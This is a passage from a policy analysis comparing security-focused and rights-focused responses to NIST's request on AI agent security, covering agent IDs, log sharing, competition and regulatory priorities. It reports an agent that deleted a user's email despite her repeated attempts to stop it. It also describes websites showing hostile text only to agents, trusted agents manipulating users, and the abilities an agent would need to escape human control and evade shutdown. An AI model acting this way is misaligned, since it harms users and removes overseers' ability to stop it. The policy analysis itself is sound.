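Rules for sharing data on agents' behavior are harder to settle than rules for keeping it. Hayum and colleagues think Congress may need to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies exchange information about threats with each other and the government, to cover this data. A rights group would reasonably ask which agencies could receive the data, and who would notice if one of them used it for purposes other than security. Toner and colleagues leave open who should have access to logs and under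 what circumstances.

Identification and anonymity conflict less than they first appear to. The ID that Hayum and colleagues propose would name an agent's developer, model and scaffolding, but not its user. The conflict arises when an ID must also show whose authority the agent has, as many of the identity proposals in CAISI's docket would require. Marta's bank needs that information, but the shop does not while the assistant is only looking at filters.

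IDs could even have helped the attacker. A website that can tell agents from people can show hostile text only to agents, so a person who checks the page later finds nothing wrong. This risk is a reason to ask which sites should be able to demand an ID, but not to abandon IDs, because a hostile site may be able to recognize agents by their behavior anyway.

Joshi's list includes human-like design, but the CNAS reply does not. Toner and colleagues discuss it under dependency, and note that manipulation by a trusted agent would be hard to detect because it happens in private conversations. Human-like design also matters for security. Hayum and colleagues treat human review as the final layer of defense, partly because people are harder to manipulate than models "for now." If Marta had confided in her assistant for months and it assured her that the $240 fee was routine, she might well have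 approved it. A security agenda that relies on human approval should therefore cover how developers make agents likable.

Security-focused writers, by contrast, give more attention to loss of control than rights-focused writers do. Hayum and colleagues list the minimum abilities an agent would need to survive without a human principal: establishing itself on outside computers, earning money to pay for hosting, improving itself, evading shutdown and copying itself. They think these abilities are not far off. The Future of Life Institute also made human control a theme of its reply to CAISI. Joshi only mentions that some experts want to halt highly autonomous agents. However, Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, who focus on rights, oppose building any fully autonomous agents.

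Some incidents fit both ideas of control. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) reports that the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her email tried repeatedly to stop it and finally had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down. Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, presents this as a security failure that discourages adoption, while under Joshi's headings it is a failure of user control. A stop button that works from a phone would address both concerns.

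The pattern reverses for users who misuse their own agents. Joshi's first question covers agents that help their users hack, while the CNAS reply mentions misused agents only in passing. CAISI had left the use of agents for cyberattacks out of its request, so this difference is weak evidence of CNAS's own priorities.

### Rights groups and the CAISI request

The best test of the labels would be rights groups' replies to the questions that CNAS answered, but no reply by CDT or the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) appears to be public. Wallsten and Oh Lam link to filings from about 70 organizations, but not from CDT, EPIC or the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Their list is selective, though. It also omits the replies from CNAS, the Future of Life Institute and BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that works with industry.

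The California Privacy Protection Agency, a state regulator, is the only organization on the list whose main job is privacy. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, it mainly addressed two of CAISI's five topics: how to assess an agent's security, and the wider questions of policy, research and collaboration. Some nonprofits went beyond threats and controls. For example, BBB National Programs' *Comments in Response to RFI* lists accountability alongside governance and security.

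Rights groups were active in other forums. On March 31, three weeks after CAISI's deadline, EPIC (2026) and 17 other organizations commented on NIST's draft guidance on testing language models. They asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement, with tests designed for areas such as housing and lending. The same day, Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights nonprofit, argued in a working paper that the privacy concerns about agents are not wholly new, but that agents heighten them by acting on a user's systems autonomously and continuously. In June, Guariglia (2026) presented EFF's views on AI's benefits and harms, and on options for government, at a House cybersecurity subcommittee hearing on AI and critical infrastructure.

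So the groups were able to write to NIST and were interested in agents. The most likely reason they did not respond is that the request looked like a matter for engineers. In the announcement, NIST (2026) said that input from people who deploy and develop agents and from computer security researchers, "among others," would inform its voluntary guidelines. A group with a few policy lawyers might reasonably have spent its time on housing and lending instead.

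That choice may have been a mistake if those guidelines later shape lawsuits and insurance. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that only one filer, an association of app developers, directly raised the effect of security standards on competition. Their list also omits the Open Markets Institute, for which competition is a central concern. They warn that whichever design for agent identity NIST chooses could become the default that every other company has to build around, giving its inventor a lasting advantage. Decisions about how much an ID reveals would be just as hard to change later.

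The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity center, now takes comments on its agent identity work on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is a term some federal agencies now use for AI). A comment from a rights group would probably add most on anonymity.

### Why the priorities differ

One explanation for the difference is that the documents address different readers. CAISI set the questions for Hayum and colleagues, while Joshi could choose which questions to put to developers. Some direct evidence supports this. Caleb Withers, one of the three people who wrote the CNAS reply, and Joshi both worked on Partnership on AI's paper about detecting agents' failures in real time, so they were able to agree on a common text when they shared a task. But that is only one paper with 13 authors, and people often sign a joint paper without sharing every priority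 in it.

The intended audience can't fully explain the difference in priorities. Joshi could have asked developers about loss of control but did not. Joshi's job also involved technical work. Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology* describes it as developing technically rigorous solutions for leaders in industry and government.

An organization's mandate also affects its priorities. EPIC defends privacy, and CNAS studies national security. But a workshop held by CSET, which has "security" in its name, covered privacy, emotional dependency and legal personhood. Partnership on AI, which has both technology companies and CDT on its policy committee, pairs "Security Protocols and Privacy Safeguards" in its first priority for 2026.

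A mandate seems to affect the reasons for a measure more than the measure itself. Mahmood, who is as clearly focused on security as anyone in this literature, wants companies and the military to adopt agents faster, and recommends that Congress protect employees who report security weaknesses at AI companies. Civil liberties groups would support the same law because it protects speech.

Security and rights advocates might also disagree over Mahmood's treatment of employees. The paper describes Chinese nationals at American AI companies as a serious security threat and recommends standards for personnel security. Part of its evidence is that more than 40% of leading AI researchers at US companies and research institutions earned their first degrees in China, but that figure measures where people studied, not what they have done. An organization that asks NIST for civil rights principles would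 want to know how a company could follow such standards without discriminating by national origin.

The kind of harm each group worries about explains their different priorities better than their readers or mandates do. Security-focused authors mostly worry about an outsider who attacks the agent, or about an agent that stops obeying anyone. They see the developer as possibly careless but on the user's side. Rights-focused authors also worry about the developer, which may profit from users' data, from their attachment to the agent or from steering them. This would explain why Hayum and colleagues are willing to let providers keep records, and why Joshi and the Open Markets Institute want limits on what providers do with them. It also fits the two groups' responses to human-like design, a harm that a company may choose to cause.

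It also affects the form of regulation. Riggs and colleagues report that commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards. Those are sensible ways to help a company that wants to be safe, but guidance alone would do little about a developer that had decided to sell Marta's appointments. The Open Markets Institute wants fiduciary duties much like the duty of loyalty in Stanford HAI's brief, which calls for action by standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress.

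Many security-focused authors also treat wider use of agents as the goal. Mahmood does so in the title, and Hayum and colleagues argue that security is increasingly the obstacle to agents delivering their economic value. Joshi, by contrast, argues that companies already deploy agents faster than they can answer basic questions about them. This difference would affect how they judge the rule that an assistant must ask before it sends personal information to anyone new. If the rule annoyed many people into giving up their assistants, Mahmood would have to count that as a serious drawback. Joshi recognizes that too many approvals can defeat the purpose of an agent, but would have more reason to accept the slower adoption.
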